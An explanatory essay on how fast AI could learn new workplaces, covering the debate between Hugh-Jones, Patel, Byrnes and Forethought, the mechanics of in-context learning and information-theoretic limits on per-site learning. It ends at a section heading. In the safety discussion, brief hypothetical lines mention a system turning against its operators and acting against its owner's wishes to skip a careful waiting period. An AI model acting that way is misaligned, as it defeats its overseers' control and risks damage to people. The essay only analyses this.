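# Can advanced AI learn each new site quickly? What in-context adaptation can and cannot absorb

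## The dispute over learning one site at a time

An AI system learns most of what it can do before anyone puts it to work, from text, images and practice tasks that its developers collect from many places. The hospitals, factories, offices and homes where it then works differ in ways that no such collection fully covers, so it has something left to learn at each one. People disagree about how much that is and how fast a very capable system could learn it. In *Training AI will take longer than you think*, an October 2025 essay for his newsletter Wyclif's Dust, the economist David Hugh-Jones imagines an AI with the unwritten skills of a good town planner in Leeds and asks whether those skills would be useful in Bristol, another English city.

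Hugh-Jones thinks nobody knows much about how such skills transfer, but he expects AI to resemble people, who spend years specialising and do not move easily between fields. He pictures "a slow grind" in which AI masters one domain after another, even if its raw intelligence is superhuman. The opposing view is that a capable general learner needs only a brief look at each new place, because it already has most of the knowledge that matters there.

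The two planners show why both views have some appeal. Leeds and Bristol apply the same English planning law and national policy, but each has its own local plan, planning committee and history with particular developers. A newcomer can read the local plan in an afternoon, but it is harder to look up which objections the committee takes seriously or which developer's drawings need a second check.

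A *site* is one place or organisation where a system works, such as a hospital, a camera location or a software team. *Per-site learning* is what the system still has to find out at a site before it works well there. Its *prior* is what it expects of the site before observing it. The planner from Leeds comes to Bristol with a good prior. She expects a committee, a local plan and complaints about parking, so she only has to learn the particulars. Someone who had never seen a planning office would need many more cases to reach the same point.

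A language model can take in those particulars in two main ways. In *fine-tuning*, engineers train the model further on data from the site, which changes its weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. With *in-context learning*, the weights stay the same and the model adapts to examples or observations in its current input. For example, a user might paste twenty past decisions of the Bristol committee above a new application and ask for a recommendation. *Few-shot learning* is learning a task from a handful of examples by either method, and *one-shot learning* is learning it from one. *Sample efficiency* is how much a learner achieves from a given number of observations.

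Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, gave a small example of in-context learning in a June 2025 essay. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the essay and answers it at length in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*. Patel sometimes drafts essays with a language model, passage by passage. The model's suggestions for the first four paragraphs are bad, so he rewrites them and shows it his versions. It then starts making good suggestions because it has learned his style from these few samples, but it loses what it learned when the session ends.

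### The case for slow learning

Stated as premises and a conclusion, the claim that AI must learn the world slowly runs as follows:

1. Sites differ in ways that affect the work.
2. Nobody has written most of these differences down, so general training does not cover them.
3. A newcomer learns them by practising at the site.
4. Practice takes calendar time, and greater intelligence does little to shorten it.
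5. Therefore AI's reach grows site by site, however clever the AI is.

People who worry about advanced AI often worry most that a system, or the company that owns it, could gain control of much of the economy before anyone could respond. If AI has to learn slowly, one site at a time, that danger shrinks. Trouble would show at the first sites while most of the world still ran without AI, and legislators and employers would have years to react. A system that turned against its operators would also depend on the people who know how a given port or power station runs. Hugh-Jones begins his essay by asking whether superintelligence will wipe out humanity by 2027, and this slow spread is a large part of why he doubts it.

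He supports the premises with an account of how developers train language models. Most training consists of predicting the next word of a text, and because the internet holds text about nearly everything, this one kind of training made models fairly good at very many tasks together. Hugh-Jones thinks this success misleads people about what comes next, because further progress depends on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task and receives a reward for success. This needs data specific to each task, since even jobs that look alike as text, such as plumbing and actuarial science, are entirely different in practice.

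Hugh-Jones bases this on an older idea from Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher. Polanyi distinguished explicit knowledge, which people can write down, from tacit knowledge, which they show only in practice. In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) he summarised this as "we can know more than we can tell". For example, people can recognise a friend's face among thousands but cannot say how. In *Personal Knowledge* (1958) he described a medical student taking a course on chest X-rays. At first the student sees only ribs and a few blotches, while the radiologist talks about scars and signs of disease. After some weeks of looking and listening, the student begins to see them too, though no one has given a rule for finding them.

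Polanyi's example of the student gives the slow side only weak support, however. The student learns from examples with a commentary, and neural networks also learn from examples, without needing a stated rule. Hugh-Jones himself grants that text can teach tacit knowledge, since a person who reads an internet forum for long enough gets a feel for its culture. So even when nobody can put a skill into words, how long an AI needs to learn it depends on how many examples the skill takes and whether the site can supply them.

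In "The Use of Knowledge in Society" (1945), an essay against central economic planning, the economist Friedrich Hayek complained that economists of his day respected scientific knowledge but overlooked knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place. His examples included the shipper who makes a living by filling empty or half-empty tramp steamers and the estate agent who knows almost entirely about temporary opportunities. Hayek argued that no planning board could collect such facts from everyone who held them and act before they went out of date, so he wanted to leave decisions to the person on the spot. He also noted how much people in any occupation still have to learn after their theoretical training.

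Hayek's shipper, unlike Polanyi's radiologist, could easily tell someone what he knows. Today the half-empty ship would probably be recorded in a booking system. The problem Hayek described was getting many such facts to one centre in time, and an AI working in the shipping office doesn't have to send them anywhere. His essay therefore supports the premise that sites differ, but does little to show that learning them is slow. It does complicate the case for fast learning, because this kind of knowledge expires and a system that has learned a site must keep learning it.

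Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, bases his version of the case on how AI companies spend their money. He points to the firms that build environments in which models rehearse using a web browser or making a financial model in Excel. If models could soon learn such things on the job, he argues, the rehearsals would be pointless, and if they cannot, AI that matches people across most jobs is not close. He accepts the objection that it is more efficient to teach a skill once, in training, than again at every company, but only for browsers and other common tools. He thinks people underrate how many of the skills in most jobs are specific to one company and context, such as the way a particular laboratory prepares its slides. These skills differ between workers, and from day to day for the same worker. In December 2025 he saw no robust and efficient way for AI to pick them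 up.

The companies' spending on rehearsals is weaker evidence than Patel claims, because a company would pay for rehearsals that improve next year's product even if it expected a far better learner the year after. But his main observation, that a job takes more than a fixed set of skills, does not depend on what the companies expect.

Patel and Hugh-Jones also explain the slowness differently. Hugh-Jones attributes it to the skills themselves, which take practice no matter who is learning them. He proposes separating "cognitive AGI" (artificial general intelligence), which reasons and learns as well as a person, from "economic AGI", which does every job as well as a person, and he expects getting from the first to the second to take a long time. Patel attributes the slowness to a defect in the models he was describing. He writes that a system that really learned as people do would spread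 through companies extremely fast, because it could read a firm's messages and shared files in minutes and draw on whatever its other copies had learned. He expected human-level learning on the job to be another five to ten years away.

### The reply

Patel quotes Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, from whom he borrows part of this. When people say that new technologies take a long time to enter an economy, Byrnes asks how highly skilled, experienced and entrepreneurial immigrants fit into a new country's economy at once. However they do it, he says, AGI "will be able to do those things too".

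The argument depends on how Byrnes defines AGI. In *Four ways learning econ makes people dumber re future AI* (2025), he defines it as a bundle of chips, algorithms, electricity and perhaps robots that can do what ambitious adults do, including founding companies, learning new skills and operating unfamiliar remote-controlled robots "after very little practice". He stresses that nothing of the sort existed when he wrote, in August 2025. The argument is therefore partly true by definition, because an AI that learns like a capable immigrant would also adapt to a new workplace like one. But the human brain is also an existence proof. It copes with new workplaces without an engineering project for each, which refutes the claim that every possible learner must learn new sites slowly. The comparison cannot settle whether a given AI system can learn them as people do.

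Immigrants also don't fit in quite as fast as Byrnes's question implies. The ones he picks did most of their learning before they arrived, over decades of training and experience, and they work among people who correct them. In many countries, even a very good foreign-trained doctor must pass local exams before treating anyone, because the hospital needs proof of her skill.

Hugh-Jones also uses the human comparison, pointing out that even a very clever person needs a long time to learn a new job. But his examples mix two kinds of move. A lawyer who wants to become a doctor changes occupation, which takes years. The planner who goes from Leeds to Bristol changes site within an occupation and doesn't need to go back to university first. Human specialisation is therefore good evidence that occupations are slow to learn, but much weaker evidence that sites are.

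Mowshowitz points out that people are expensive to train too. He notes that many employees bring in less than they cost for years, and that apprenticeships take up senior staff's expensive time and involve expensive real-world mistakes. He cites a guess by the AI model Claude Opus, which he finds reasonable, that people spend one hour learning for every two hours working, with a little under half of that learning done on the job. He argues that hardly any company has put comparable effort into teaching an AI its work, so the poor results from giving an AI a few written instructions are weak evidence of what is possible. An AI that only matched people in sample efficiency would still be expensive to train at some sites, since people are.

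The boldest forecast of fast learning comes from *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), published by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. The essay supposes that AI systems become able to do AI research and then improve AI software very rapidly inside a data centre, a process known as a software intelligence explosion. The resulting systems would be excellent at AI research but untrained in most other work. The essay concludes that they would still learn real-world tasks at least as efficiently as people do, through better training algorithms, stronger in-context learning, practice on data that the AI generates from a little real data, and new methods. One reason to expect these to work outside the data centre is that learning algorithms tend to transfer between domains even where trained models do not. The essay's guess is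 that AI would then learn to automate most work in competitive industries within a year.

The guess includes an estimate of how fast the data could arrive. If a thousand people in each job recorded their screens and wore cameras on their heads, AI would have about 300 years of experience of that job within four months. The arithmetic is right, since a thousand times four months is 333 years. But in town planning, those years would be collected across many councils. They would give an AI an excellent prior about how councils vary without showing it the committee of a city where nobody wore a camera. They would also all come from the same four months of the calendar, with nothing from the other eight. Forethought concedes part of this criticism, saying that skills very specific to one role would take longer because the AI would have to shadow the one person who does the job.

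Companies might also refuse to hand over their data, since it is often what sets them apart from competitors. Forethought considers this a more serious obstacle to broad deployment than any technical one. Its preferred solution is an exclusive arrangement, in which the developer fine-tunes a model on one company's data for use only at that company. Forethought accepts that learning would be slower than if many firms pooled their data, that staff may resist being replaced, and that customers' data may raise legal problems. It expects competition to overcome the resistance, because once one firm in an industry has adopted AI, the others will soon have to follow. That may be true of hedge funds, but it does not apply to planning departments, which have no competitors. This is presumably why the forecast covers only competitive industries.

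Two further points weaken the optimistic conclusion, even for someone who accepts most of its premises. First, if an AI needs three months to learn each site, and copies of it start at ten thousand sites on the same day, all ten thousand are done in three months. Slow learning at each site slows overall progress only if something also stops the copies from learning in parallel, such as a shortage of computing power or the reluctance of site owners. Second, AI research is itself work at a site, and AI companies have full access to that site, as Forethought observes. The need to learn each site could therefore delay AI's entry into hospitals and ports by years without delaying the improvement of AI, and the systems that eventually arrived there would be more capable.

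### Four meanings of "cheap"

Each side can find sites that fit its view, partly because "cheap to learn" has at least four meanings. It can mean that the learner needs few observations, or that little calendar time passes between its first day at the site and good work there. It can mean that learning takes little money, counting computing, equipment and the hours staff spend explaining things or checking results. It can also mean that the learner makes few serious mistakes.

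A site can be easy to learn by one of these measures and hard by another. Forethought's recording scheme, in which a thousand people wear cameras for every job, needs an enormous number of observations and a great deal of money. But it takes only four months, and the AI breaks nothing because it only watches. Patel's imagined AI, which reads a company's whole archive in minutes, also uses millions of observations, but they cost almost nothing because the company has already made them. He objects to building a separate training pipeline for every small laboratory task mainly because even a pipeline that works well might cost more than the task is worth.

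At other sites, the main limit is instead the wait for results. A planner who wants to know whether a certain kind of refusal survives an appeal may need only one or two results, but each takes months to arrive. Better sample efficiency would not shorten the wait, because the planner already needs so few. In a hospital, the main limit may be the harm a mistake could do. A system might be able to work out the right local dose of a drug from a dozen trials, in a week and for little money, but the hospital would still forbid the trials if one of them could kill a patient.

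Calendar time matters most for the argument about safety. A rich developer can buy computing and staff time and collect observations at thousands of sites at once, but it cannot make an appeal or a harvest come sooner. The risk of damaging mistakes slows AI down mainly by adding calendar time, because a careful owner makes the system watch for months before letting it act. A reckless owner, or a system acting against its owner's wishes, could skip that wait and accept the damage.

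## How a model learns from examples in its input

Suppose a factory wants a language model to judge scratched parts the way its inspector does. An engineer pastes thirty of the inspector's past decisions into the model's input, each a short description of a part followed by "pass" or "reject". At the end she adds a description of a new part and leaves the verdict for the model to fill in.

Nearly all current language models are transformers, neural networks that rely on an operation called attention. The software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The lists then pass through a stack of layers. In an attention layer, the model's weights turn each list into three new ones: a query, a key and a value. The layer compares the query q of the current token with the key kᵢ of each token so far, and mixes the values vᵢ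 according to how well they match:

output = Σ aᵢvᵢ, with aᵢ proportional to exp(q·kᵢ / √d)

The shares aᵢ add up to one, and d is the length of the query and key lists. If the new part has a scratch across a seal, earlier parts with scratches across seals can get larger shares, so their verdicts count for more in the mixture. The layer adds the mixture to the current token's list, a small network processes the sum, and the next layer repeats these steps on the result. After the last layer, the model turns the final list into a probability for each possible next token. It might give "reject" a probability of 40 per cent without the inspector's decisions in its input and 85 per cent with them.

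The examples change the model's activations, the temporary numbers it computes for that input, but leave its weights unchanged, so the adaptation ends with the session.

This ability became widely known in 2020 with OpenAI's GPT-3. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) described a model with 175 billion weights, ten times as many as any earlier model of its kind. The model received each task purely as text, with a few worked examples and no further training. It came close to the best fine-tuned systems on some tasks but struggled on others. The Gradient's *In-Context Learning, In Context*, a history of the subject, notes that GPT-3 showed no clear in-context learning on the Winograd dataset, a set of puzzles about what a pronoun refers to, and that larger models made better use of the examples than smaller ones. Nobody had trained GPT-3 specifically to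 learn from examples, so researchers began looking for an explanation.

### Recognising a familiar task

*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) proposes that the model works out which of many familiar tasks it is facing. To predict the next word of a document, a model has to infer what kind of document it is. Short biographies, for example, tend to give a name, then a nationality, then an occupation. If a user writes that Albert Einstein was German and Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, and then begins a sentence about Marie Curie, GPT-3 gives "Polish" the highest probability. On this account, the model learns from the examples only that the task is to name nationalities, and nothing about Curie herself.

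As a formula, with "task" for what Xie and colleagues call a concept:

p(answer | examples) = Σ p(answer | task) × p(task | examples)

The sum runs over all the tasks the model knows, and each task's prediction is weighted by the task's probability given the examples. By Bayes' rule, that probability is proportional to the task's prior probability times the probability of seeing these examples if that task were the right one.

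In the factory example, suppose the model considers only two rules. The inspector rejects 90 per cent of scratched parts under the strict rule and 30 per cent under the lenient rule. Most factories in the model's training data are lenient, so it starts with a probability of 20 per cent for the strict rule. The inspector then rejects the first three scratched parts. Each rejection triples the odds of the strict rule, because a rejection is three times as likely under that rule.

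| Rejections so far | Probability of the strict rule | Predicted chance of rejecting the next part |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 42% |
| 1 | 43% | 56% |
| 2 | 69% | 72% |
| 3 | 87% | 82% |

A pass is seven times as likely under the lenient rule as under the strict one, so if the inspector had passed the third part, the probability of the strict rule would have dropped from 69 to 24 per cent.

Three observations help a lot here because the model already has both rules and only has to choose between them. Xie and colleagues proved that, as examples accumulate, the prediction becomes as good as possible under two main conditions. The right task must be among those the model can choose from, and the examples must distinguish it from the others clearly enough to outweigh the odd format of a prompt, which joins sentences that would rarely follow each other in real text.

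The second condition matters most for a new site. Suppose the inspector rejects scratched parts only when they are going to one fussy customer, who receives 60 per cent of them. After a hundred scratched parts and sixty rejections, a model with only the two rules would favour the lenient one by about 600,000 to one. It would keep predicting rejection 30 per cent of the time, and further examples would make it more certain of the lenient rule. *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, a LessWrong essay, raises this as an objection to expecting too much of language models. In the comments, the essayist argues that Bayesian inference is limited by its set of hypotheses, however long the context.

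The objection is sound, but how much it matters depends on how wide that set is. A large language model has read about many factories, and rules that depend on the customer are not unusual, so it would probably consider one if the descriptions mentioned the customer. Xie and colleagues also proved that longer examples reduce the error, because the inputs carry information as well as the answers. A full record of each part can therefore be more useful than a list of verdicts alone.

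### Fitting a new rule

Choosing among familiar tasks does not obviously explain how a model could learn a rule with numbers it has never seen. In *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022) tested whether a model could learn such a rule, using a small transformer of 9.5 million weights trained from scratch on sequences of numbers instead of text. Each sequence followed its own hidden rule, y = w·x, in which the answer y is a weighted sum of the 20 numbers in the input x. The model had to predict each answer from its input and the examples before it.

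Least squares, the standard statistical method, can find 20 unknown weights exactly from 20 examples without noise. The transformer's error, as a normalised squared difference, was 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40. The model had learned a general method for fitting linear rules, since recalling rules from training would have produced much larger errors. It met 32 million rules in training, and using the closest of them would have left an error of about 0.2. When Garg and colleagues trained it on only 10,000 rules, the closest would have left an error of about 0.5, yet the model did about as well as before.

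Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, tried to identify the method. One candidate was ridge regression, which estimates the weights as

w = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀy

where X holds the inputs of the examples, y holds their answers, I is the identity matrix and λ is a penalty on large weights. With a single input this reduces to w = Σxᵢyᵢ / (Σxᵢ² + λ). When there are few examples, λ makes up much of the denominator and keeps the estimate near zero. As they accumulate, the sum of squares outgrows λ and the data decide. With λ at zero, the formula becomes ordinary least squares.

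Akyürek and colleagues proved that a transformer of modest size can carry out the steps of ridge regression. Their trained models closely matched least squares when the examples had no noise, and the larger ones behaved like Bayesian estimators when there was noise. Ridge regression connects the two accounts. If the weights and the noise both follow bell curves, the best λ is the variance of the noise divided by the expected variance of the weights. With that λ, ridge regression gives the same prediction as Bayesian inference over every possible linear rule, so λ plays the same role as the 20 per cent in the factory example.

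von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, showed how attention could do the fitting. Gradient descent is the method that developers use to train neural networks: it measures the error on some examples and moves the weights a small step in the direction that reduces it. Starting from a linear rule with all its weights at zero, one step on N examples gives this prediction for a new case:

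ŷ = (η/N) Σ yᵢ (xᵢ·x_new)

Here η sets the step size. The formula has the same form as attention, because the product xᵢ·x_new compares the new case with an old one, as attention compares a query with a key, and the old answer yᵢ serves as the value. Von Oswald and colleagues trained a single layer of simplified attention, without the exponential, on such problems, and its predictions matched those of one step of gradient descent almost perfectly. The rule being improved exists only in the activations, and the transformer's own weights stay fixed. The researchers expected their result to explain only a limited part of what full transformers do.

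### Do the accounts hold for large models?

Researchers have since amended both accounts but kept them. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) applies the Bayesian formula to large language models, where earlier work had mostly used toy problems. It also extends the Bayesian framework to activation steering, in which researchers change a model's activations directly instead of giving it examples.

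Large models are not strictly Bayesian, however. *AutoElicit* (2024) cites evidence that they violate the martingale property. Under this property, when the order of the examples carries no information, a Bayesian learner's current forecast must equal the average of the forecasts it expects to make after the next example. If a learner violates it, its forecasts drift in a predictable direction even though it has learned nothing. An engineer therefore cannot treat the model's stated 87 per cent as a proper posterior probability, even if the examples have moved that figure in the right direction.

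*Learning without training* (2025) notes that earlier studies mostly used prompts made of neat input-answer pairs, whereas real input contains manuals, emails and half-finished conversations. It treats the context as an implicit change to the network's weights, so that the network acts as if it had been briefly retrained. In *Context-Adaptive Inference*, Yao, Jia and colleagues (2026) proved that explicitly adapting a model's parameters and adapting it through its input are both equivalent to a form of ridge regression based on similarity between cases. Their proof assumes squared error, a linear final step and fixed internal features, and a language model in ordinary use meets none of these conditions exactly.

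Some findings suggest that models use examples more to recognise a familiar task than to fit a new one. In 2022 Sewon Min and colleagues replaced the correct answers in prompts with random ones, and accuracy on classification tasks often fell only a little. The examples had apparently helped mainly by showing the format and the possible answers. In 2025 Kayo Yin and Jacob Steinhardt found that few-shot learning in larger language models depends mostly on attention heads (the parallel units within an attention layer) that carry a compact representation of the task. In the factory, a model that recognises "quality inspection" from a few lines will be useful quickly, but it may rely on what inspectors usually do and give too little weight to the examples from this particular inspector.

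In-context learning can also fade as training continues. *Toward understanding in-context vs in-weight learning* (2025) describes small experiments in which it appeared and then weakened, and the model came to rely on what its weights had stored. Whether this happens depends on the training data. Developers who want a model to adapt quickly therefore have to watch for this loss and cannot assume that more training always helps.

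### When earlier examples get in the way

Everything so far assumes that the examples in the context all follow one rule. At a real site, the rule may change partway through the record, for instance when the factory gets a new customer. *When Context Sticks* (Rød, Streit and colleagues, 2026) studied such changes using small transformers like those Garg and colleagues built, but with only two inputs and two types of rule. A linear rule was y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and a quadratic rule was y = (w₁x₁² + w₂x₂²)/√3, with new weights each time.

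Rød and colleagues trained three models on linear and quadratic rules in different orders. One model was given only linear rules in the first half of training and only quadratic ones in the second. Another was given linear rules first and then a mixture. The last was given both types in random order throughout. No training sequence switched from one type to the other. In the test, each model received up to 20 linear examples, then up to 20 quadratic ones, and had to predict the answer to a new quadratic case. The researchers averaged the squared error over 1,000 trials for each combination.

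When no linear examples came first, the error was almost always zero once the model had more than two quadratic examples. This is about as fast as it could learn, since the rule has two unknown weights. Putting linear examples first raised the error, and the first few had a disproportionate effect when only a few quadratic examples followed. Further quadratic examples lowered the error again, but each helped less than the last. The model with random training recovered least, and after a long run of linear examples, extra quadratic ones barely improved it. The model that had finished its training on quadratic rules recovered fastest, but it did worse when quadratic examples came before linear ones, because it had partly forgotten how to handle linear rules.

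The Bayesian account suggests that this happens because every training sequence followed a single rule from start to finish. Given ten linear examples and four quadratic ones, a model therefore fitted one rule to all fourteen. Training on sequences that switch rules might remove much of the effect, but Rød and colleagues deliberately left such sequences out. They also warn against applying their figures to large language models, which have been trained on many texts in which somebody announces that a rule has changed. A line such as "new customer from 1 March, stricter standard" gives a language model a clue that the small transformers never received.

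Language models become less accurate, though, when their context is crowded. In 2023 Eric Nuertey Coleman and colleagues tested Vicuna-13B, a chat model, on questions about short stories. It answered every question correctly when given one story at a time, but its accuracy fell to about 75 per cent with eight stories in the same context. Deleting the older stories helped, but summarising them did not. An engineer who keeps adding examples to the factory's prompt should therefore also remove old ones.

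### Retrieval, notes and small weight updates

A context holds a limited amount of text, but a site's records may run to millions of pages. Engineers have several ways to deal with this and often combine them.

With retrieval, a search system searches the site's records for those most relevant to each new case and adds them to the model's input. For a part with a scratched seal, it might find the inspector's last ten decisions about seals. The model then learns from them in context. Staff can see which records the system used and correct it by replacing a document. But if the search misses the one email that explains the fussy customer, the model won't have that information.

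The model can also write notes for itself. After a hundred decisions, it might record that the inspector rejects any scratch that crosses a seal, and the next session would begin with that note. A note takes up far less room than the cases it summarizes, and people can read and correct it. But if the model drew the wrong conclusion, later sessions start with the mistake and lack the cases that could reveal it. Notes work better for facts and rules than for skills such as judging a scratch by eye.

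A third approach is to take a few steps of gradient descent at the site. Engineers often use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. For a 4,000 by 4,000 weight matrix, the addition might be the product of a 4,000 by 8 matrix and an 8 by 4,000 matrix, which means training 64,000 numbers instead of 16 million. The update takes up no room in the context and can store patterns that nobody has put into words. But it needs more preparation than a prompt, because someone has to assemble the training examples and test whether the update has damaged other abilities.

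The difference between this approach and in-context learning is smaller than it seems. In the simple case that von Oswald and colleagues analysed, a gradient step and a layer of attention give the same prediction. In practice, the two approaches differ mostly in how much information they can hold, how easily staff can inspect them, and how long the result lasts, which a later section covers.

### Do models need a million times more data than people?

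Patel's best-known argument against fast learning is about sample efficiency. In *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026), he estimates that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour, or some 200 million tokens from birth to adulthood. Developers train leading models on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, which he calls close to a million-fold difference. That figure is the top of a wide range, since it requires 200 trillion tokens, but the gap is still very large at 10 trillion, which is 50,000 times the person's total.

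One objection is that evolution has already trained the human brain. Patel answers that the genome holds only about three gigabytes, of which one or two per cent codes for proteins, while a leading model's weights take up terabytes. Another objection is that children also see and touch things, which would raise their total to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens. He replies that people born blind or deaf are no less intelligent. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* considers a different explanation, that children can choose what to learn next. In theory this could account for the whole gap, but the essay presents this as doubtful because children will happily watch the same video hundreds of times.

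Patel also argues that larger models would not close the gap. He relies on the Chinchilla scaling law, which DeepMind researchers fitted in 2022. It gives a model's loss, or error in predicting text, as E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ, where N is the number of weights, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants. With the published exponents, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, the best use of a fixed computing budget makes the second term 0.82 times as large as the third. An infinitely large model would remove the second term, so the third could grow by a factor of 1.82 without raising the loss. Because the third term changes slowly with D, the model would then need 1.82^(1/0.28), or about 8.5, times less data, which Patel rounds to ten.

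The calculation is right, but it concerns the data needed to train a model, not the data the trained model needs at a new site. The scaling law predicts average error on text, and models with the same average error can differ in how well they learn from examples. In small experiments with artificial text, Xie and colleagues found that larger models learned better in context than smaller ones with the same training loss. The scaling law therefore doesn't set a minimum number of examples that a model needs at the factory.

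Several replies to Patel make a similar distinction. O'Neill, in *I agree with Dwarkesh that the million-fold sample efficiency gap is real*, accepts the figure but thinks it measures "the wrong loop". In *The sample efficiency black hole* (2026), a discussion of Patel's essay, the commenter orbital-decay says the fair comparison is with in-context learning, which can work from a few examples or even one. A developer pays to train on the trillions of tokens once, and every site then uses the same model. Patel himself says developers can afford to be "ludicrously inefficient" because they spread the expense over billions of sessions.

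He answers that even if the trillions of tokens only make up for evolution and childhood, models still need enormous amounts of data for each skill added afterwards. An educated person does not need a hundred professors to learn another programming language, but AI companies hire hundreds of experts per skill, even for polishing Word documents, to write sample solutions and marking schemes. A model may then attempt each practice task hundreds or thousands of times. Forethought, which is otherwise much more optimistic, agrees that current training works like this. It points out that models learned about the transformer from millions of blog posts, tutorials and programs, and that they would not learn a new technique nearly as well from a handful of papers.

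This is good evidence about training but weaker evidence about sites. The companies are paying for skills that must work for every customer, without examples and with few errors. Teaching those skills takes far more data than showing one model how one inspector judges scratches. The commenter and Patel can both be right about programming languages, because a model with the manual in its context may write working code in a language it has never seen and still be far from an expert in it.

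Patel's answer does apply when a site requires a skill the model lacks. Suppose the factory's inspector judges parts by the sound they make when tapped, and the model has had little training on sound. Thirty recordings in the context may barely help, because they match no familiar task and the model's features do not capture the differences the inspector hears. Someone would have to train the skill into the weights with data on the scale Patel describes, and a single factory cannot hire hundreds of inspectors to produce it.

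## How many observations a new site needs

The factory's model learned a great deal from three rejected parts because it only had to choose between two rules, but it might have learned almost nothing from thirty recordings of tapped parts. The number of observations a learner needs is roughly its remaining uncertainty about the site, given its prior, divided by the information each observation provides. Information theory and statistics give formulas for this that apply to any learner, whether a person, a current language model or something far more capable.

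### Counting the possibilities

Suppose a hospital's software has 20 settings that affect the work, each with two possible values. For example, weights may be in kilograms or pounds, and a "daily" dose may be due at eight in the morning or at the hour of admission. If the settings are independent and a newcomer has no reason to expect one value over the other, there are 2²⁰, or about a million, equally likely configurations. The answer to a yes-or-no question can at best halve that number on average, so identifying one of N equally likely configurations takes at least log₂ N answers, or 20 in this case. A yes-or-no answer provides one *bit* of information when both answers are equally likely.

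How long it takes to collect 20 bits depends on how the hospital supplies them. If a page of documentation lists all the settings, a system that can read it learns them in seconds. If there is no such page and each working day exposes one setting, the system needs 20 working days. A more capable system would need just as long, because nothing reveals the last setting until the last day.

The settings at real hospitals are rarely independent, so a model with a good prior can infer some from others. If the software comes from one of two suppliers, and each supplier fixes 15 of the settings differently, a single clue that identifies the supplier determines all 15. The hospital therefore has six unknown bits instead of 20, one for the supplier and five for the remaining settings.

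The possible values of a setting are rarely equally likely, either. Suppose each setting has its usual value at 90 per cent of hospitals. The uncertainty is then only 0.47 bits per setting, or 9.4 bits in all, and a system that could check several settings together would need about ten yes-or-no answers on average. It might first check whether six settings all have their usual values, which is true 53 per cent of the time. Medical laboratories use a similar method when they pool samples from many patients to find the few who are infected. But if the system can observe only one setting a day, it still needs 20 days to be certain of them all. Knowing the usual values does improve its *zero-shot performance*, meaning how well it does before it has seen anything from the site. By assuming the usual value everywhere, it gets about 18 of the 20 settings right on the first morning.

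A learner that may sometimes be wrong needs fewer observations. Fano's inequality, which Robert Fano derived at MIT in the early 1950s, limits how many fewer. If the learner may pick the wrong site with probability d, and each observation reveals at most C bits, then

n ≥ ((1 − d) log₂ N − 1) / C

In *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation*, Scarlett and Cevher (2019) start with the information still missing after the learner guesses the site. Learning whether the guess is right takes at most one bit. If it is wrong, which happens a fraction d of the time, finding the right site takes at most another log₂ N bits. So on average at most 1 + d log₂ N bits are still missing, and the observations must have supplied the rest.

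For the hospital, with a 10 per cent chance of error, the bound is 17 reliable answers. The bound rises quickly if staff answer from memory and each answer has some independent chance of being wrong.

| Chance that an answer is wrong | Bits per answer | Fewest answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 17 |
| 10% | 0.53 | 33 |
| 25% | 0.19 | 91 |
| 50% | 0 | no number is enough |

These are minimums, and a real learner may need more. With 17 reliable answers about 17 settings, the system would have to guess the other three and would get them all right only one time in eight. A hospital that can accept up to two wrong settings is easier to learn, because each guess at the full set of settings then counts as correct for 211 of the million possibilities. Scarlett and Cevher's version of the inequality for approximate answers lowers the minimum from 17 to 11.

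The bound applies to every algorithm, because a learner computes its guess from its observations, and computation cannot add information about the site. Scarlett and Cevher show that the bound also holds when the learner chooses each question based on earlier answers. Good questions increase the information in each answer, up to a maximum of C bits.

### Measuring a quantity

Other site differences are matters of degree. A factory's oven may run hotter than its dial shows, for instance, and a control system has to learn by how much. Let t be the standard deviation of this offset across factories, and s the standard deviation of the noise in one reading. If both follow bell curves and the readings are independent, the variance that remains after n readings is

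1 / (1/t² + n/s²)

The typical error is the square root of this. To reduce it to a target e, the system needs n = s²(1/e² − 1/t²) readings. The table gives n for a target of 0.1 degrees.

| Spread across factories (t) | Noise in one reading (s) | Readings needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 99 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 25 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 75 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0 |

Halving the thermometer's noise cuts the number of readings needed to a quarter. A prior is worth s²/t² readings, so with s = 1 it is worth one reading when t = 1, 25 when t = 0.2 and 100 when t = 0.1. At a factory that needs high precision, knowing the offset five times more precisely in advance saves only about a quarter of the readings, while knowing it ten times more precisely saves all of them. An AI could therefore know a great deal about ovens and still have most of the measuring left to do there. If an error of half a degree is acceptable, three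 readings are enough even with the vaguest prior in the table.

The system needs a value for t, which normally comes from other factories. Yao and colleagues describe the standard tool, a hierarchical model. Each site has its own value, drawn from a shared distribution that the model estimates using data from all the sites. They note that a single observation cannot determine a site's parameters unless the model assumes some structure of this kind.

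An overconfident prior can be worse than none. Suppose the system has seen only a few very similar ovens and estimates the spread t as 0.1 degrees when it is actually 1 degree. It would take no readings, and its typical error would be a full degree. Even if an engineer made it take 99 readings, it would give them only about half the weight in its estimate and still be off by about half a degree. With no prior, the same 99 readings would reduce the error to 0.1 degrees.

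The formula also fails when the observations share an error. If the thermometer always reads 0.3 degrees too high, averaging a thousand readings won't remove the error, and correcting it requires comparison with a second thermometer.

### Paying once for what sites share

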